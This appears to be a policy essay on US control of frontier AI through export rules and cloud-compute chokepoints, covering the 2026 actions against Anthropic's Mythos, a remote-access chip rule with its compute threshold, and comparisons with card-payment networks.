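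In April, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos that was unusually good at hacking. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government early access to their most capable models. The review period was 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

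Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, the version Anthropic had released to the public. Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on use by foreigners, but Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone until 1 July, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. Identity checks of the kind proposed for cloud companies might have kept the models available to Americans, but they would have required every user to show a passport.

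Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the apparent trigger was a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. If the account is right, a cloud company did alert the government to a problem with a model, but without any of the thresholds or procedures the researchers had proposed. Transformer called the decision "entirely arbitrary" and could not tell whether the motive was safety or dislike of Anthropic, which had been fighting the Defense Department since February.

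The legal basis was weak. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog examines the theory of deemed exports, under which giving a foreigner controlled technology counts as exporting it, even inside the United States. The essay objects that a model's future answers do not exist yet, and that the Commerce Department itself has said potential access is not a release. The department could instead have relied on its list of controlled items, but the entry for model weights came from the Diffusion Rule, which the department had disowned a year earlier.

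OpenAI then limited its own release, previewing GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners and saying the government had asked it to start that way. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a broad launch. Because OpenAI had agreed to a request, there was no mandatory permit system for a court to stop. An article in Just Security, a site on law and national security, had argued that courts would quickly stop such a system if it lacked a basis in statute.

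The administration finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. Conner points out that outsiders do not know which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops a company from sharing a model with a foreign government. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the advocacy group Protect Democracy to obtain the text. Mastercard, by contrast, publishes its Rule 5.12.7, although the rule is vague.

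### The November rule on rented chips

The Commerce Department turned to computing providers again on 19 November 2026. American law already required a licence to ship advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in Malaysia or elsewhere. The new rule covers this remote access. The department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued it, but the agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

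Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes a US rule on who can use advanced chips remotely. A supplier needs a licence to send such chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. If a data centre takes on such customers after it has the chips, whoever holds the chips also needs a licence. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

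"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation:

- One H100 chip: about 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A cluster of 760 such chips is under 4% of the size of Amazon's 20,000-chip machine. Running nonstop at full speed and the same 16-bit precision, it would take more than four years to reach Biden's old training threshold of 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers a good deal of ordinary business computing as well as the training of leading models. By the power figures that Sastry and colleagues give, 760 chips draw about one megawatt, which is too little to notice by satellite, so enforcement at this scale has to rely on paperwork.

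The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. Sites that work together as a single system count as one, so a provider can't stay under the rule's chip limit by splitting a customer's chips across its own buildings. A customer that rents 700 chips from each of three unconnected providers might still avoid the limit, although training one model across all three would be slow and awkward.

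The department reviews licence applications case by case. Recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops, are exempt. Exporters now also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the chips are for American companies (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions. The rule also formally deletes most of the Diffusion Rule, including the entry for model weights.

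### Computing compared with card payments

Computing shares the properties that make card payments a chokepoint, but only for large customers.

| | Computing for AI | Card payments |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the activity | Easy for the largest clusters, hard for a few chips | Every payment passes through the network, however small |
| Shutting a customer out | The owner can disconnect a renter at once; a chip already sold keeps working | An acquirer can drop a seller, and the MATCH list warns the others |
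| Measuring it | Chips and operations | Sales, chargebacks and types of business |
| Concentration | One dominant chip designer and three large clouds, but dozens of smaller chip renters | Two main networks, many acquirers |
| Who writes the rule | Governments on exports; each provider in its own terms | The networks |
| What the supplier sees | The customer, the amount and roughly the type of job | The seller, the amount and the type of business |
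| What a refused party can do | Apply for a licence if an export rule caused the refusal; otherwise find another provider | Write to the acquirer |

Revenue per customer explains why acquirers refuse too many customers, while Sastry and colleagues feared that clouds would refuse too few. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, a customer renting 760 of them pays about $13 million a year. A cloud company will pay lawyers to keep that customer, whereas the acquirer of the small image site earned $600 a year from it. A cloud company would probably drop a large AI developer only under government pressure. It would treat small customers as a bank does, so the number of lawful users who lose service by mistake depends on the threshold.

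A supplier's measurements also mean different things in the two systems. A high rate of chargebacks is some evidence that a seller is cheating people, while a large amount of computing shows that a customer could be building a powerful model, which is not evidence of wrongdoing. A small amount of computing reveals almost nothing about content. Training a LoRA of a real woman takes 15 minutes on a gaming card, or around 10^17 operations, about a billionth of Biden's threshold. None of the businesses that lost payment processing over sexual content would have come near that threshold. A government could use computing providers to find companies that train very large models, but it would learn almost nothing about who makes fake nudes.

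Refused customers are somewhat better off under export law than under card-network rules. The Commerce Department publishes its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, and a listed organisation can ask to be removed. The MATCH list is private, and no independent body hears complaints about it. Anyone may also comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027, whereas performers had no chance to comment on Mastercard's adult-content standard. The advantage is smaller in court, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the law under which people normally sue federal agencies. A company that loses a licence can appeal within the department but has few grounds for a lawsuit. This is partly why the Center for American Progress wants Congress to guarantee judicial review of any restriction on an AI model.

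When a cloud company drops a customer under the company's own terms, the customer has little more legal remedy than a seller on Steam. Parler, for example, asked a court for an injunction against Amazon and was refused.

### Small models and published weights

Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that a threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because developers can get the same ability from less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a threshold that barely caught a dangerous model in 2024 would miss an equally capable model trained with a quarter of the computing in 2026. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* adds that later training that uses little computing can change what a model does without crossing the threshold. It argues that computing is "a screen, not a definition of risk", and that regulators should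 also test for dangerous abilities and be able to update the criteria.

Egan and Heim proposed adjusting the threshold over time. Lowering it would keep up with better algorithms, but it would also cover more ordinary customers every year, until the scheme resembled the 2024 proposal. The researchers argue more convincingly that the first developer to reach a new ability usually needs far more computing than those who copy it later. Oversight of the largest runs would therefore give governments some warning before the ability spread. Sastry and colleagues suggest using that time, and the computing that governments can control, to prepare defences against what people will later do on hardware nobody can supervise.

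Open-weight models are harder to govern because the warning may be all a government gets. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. A cloud company could refuse to host a particular open model, but the user could run it elsewhere, as Civitai's users did with the models it deleted. Checking models at the training stage helps only if somebody has the power to stop publication. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government a narrow path to that power. Courts now expect clear authority from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic importance, and they no longer defer to an agency's own reading of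 an ambiguous law.

This objection is strong against the cloud scheme as a complete system of AI regulation, but weaker against using the scheme to identify who is training the largest models, since even a developer who plans to publish the weights must first train the model somewhere.

### Foreign clouds and customers' secrets

Commerce's 2024 proposal covered American cloud companies, so a customer who didn't want to answer the required questions could have rented from a foreign company. The November rule closes much of this gap because it applies to the chips, wherever the data centre is. A provider in Singapore has to follow American law to keep buying Nvidia's products, much as a bank in any country has to follow Mastercard's rules to accept its cards.

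Refusing customers gives them a reason to build alternatives. Russia created its own card system, Mir, after Visa and Mastercard cut off some Russian banks in 2014. Sastry and colleagues list the same danger for chips, along with smuggling and evasion. Making advanced chips is much harder than copying a card network, so China should take longer to build an alternative, but a chokepoint that the United States uses often may not last. Egan and Heim proposed reducing the danger by agreeing on common standards with other governments. The November rule instead threatens uncooperative countries with penalties.

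Cloud customers' computing may also involve secrets, such as medical records, unreleased products or military work. Amazon, Microsoft and Google build AI models that compete with those of their own customers, so a rule that makes Google record how much computing a rival uses, and for what, gives Google useful information about that rival. Sastry and colleagues warn that the government's copy of such records might leak.

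Proponents reply that a cloud company needs to know only the type and amount of computing, and only for very large jobs. This protects customers better than reading their files would, and the company needs most of this information for billing anyway. The approach works for a rule about scale but less well for a rule with exceptions. For example, a cloud company that relies on the November rule's exemption for recommendation systems has to know that the customer is running one, and asking may not be enough if the customer has a reason to lie.

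### Pressure in place of law

In June and July 2026, the administration decided when two companies could release their models, even though its order disclaimed licensing, scholars doubted its legal theory and outsiders could not read its framework. These events count most directly against the idea that officials would work through published rules. A cloud company might be even easier to influence, since it sells to federal agencies and now needs an export licence for any data centre that rents significant computing to Chinese companies. If an official asked it to drop an AI customer, it would have much more to lose by refusing than Visa had when Sheriff Dart wrote about Backpage.

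*NRA v. Vullo* might help the customer if the official was trying to suppress speech. It is unsettled whether a model's weights count as speech. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. Courts have usually required permit systems that affect speech to have clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge, and to place the burden of proof on the government. While the framework remains secret, it cannot be shown to have clear standards.

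The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, concludes that the government should not build a chokepoint at all. It warns that whoever wins the next election will inherit the chokepoint, and that it will become "a tool of political power". The institute prefers the testing that Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily allowed the Commerce Department to do since 2024, with a few weeks' notice of major new abilities. That would require no new law.

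But voluntary cooperation was already in place when the department used export controls against Anthropic, and OpenAI's later agreement to delay its launch was also voluntary. The lack of a licensing law did not protect either company. The Center for American Progress, which objects to the administration's use of the power, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily. It wants Congress to allow this openly, with disclosure and access to the courts.

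Sastry and colleagues asked for similar safeguards in 2024 and advised governments to use such controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting in advance. Their proposal depends more on those safeguards than on the four properties of computing, because the properties let a government cut off an AI developer through its suppliers with or without a good reason.
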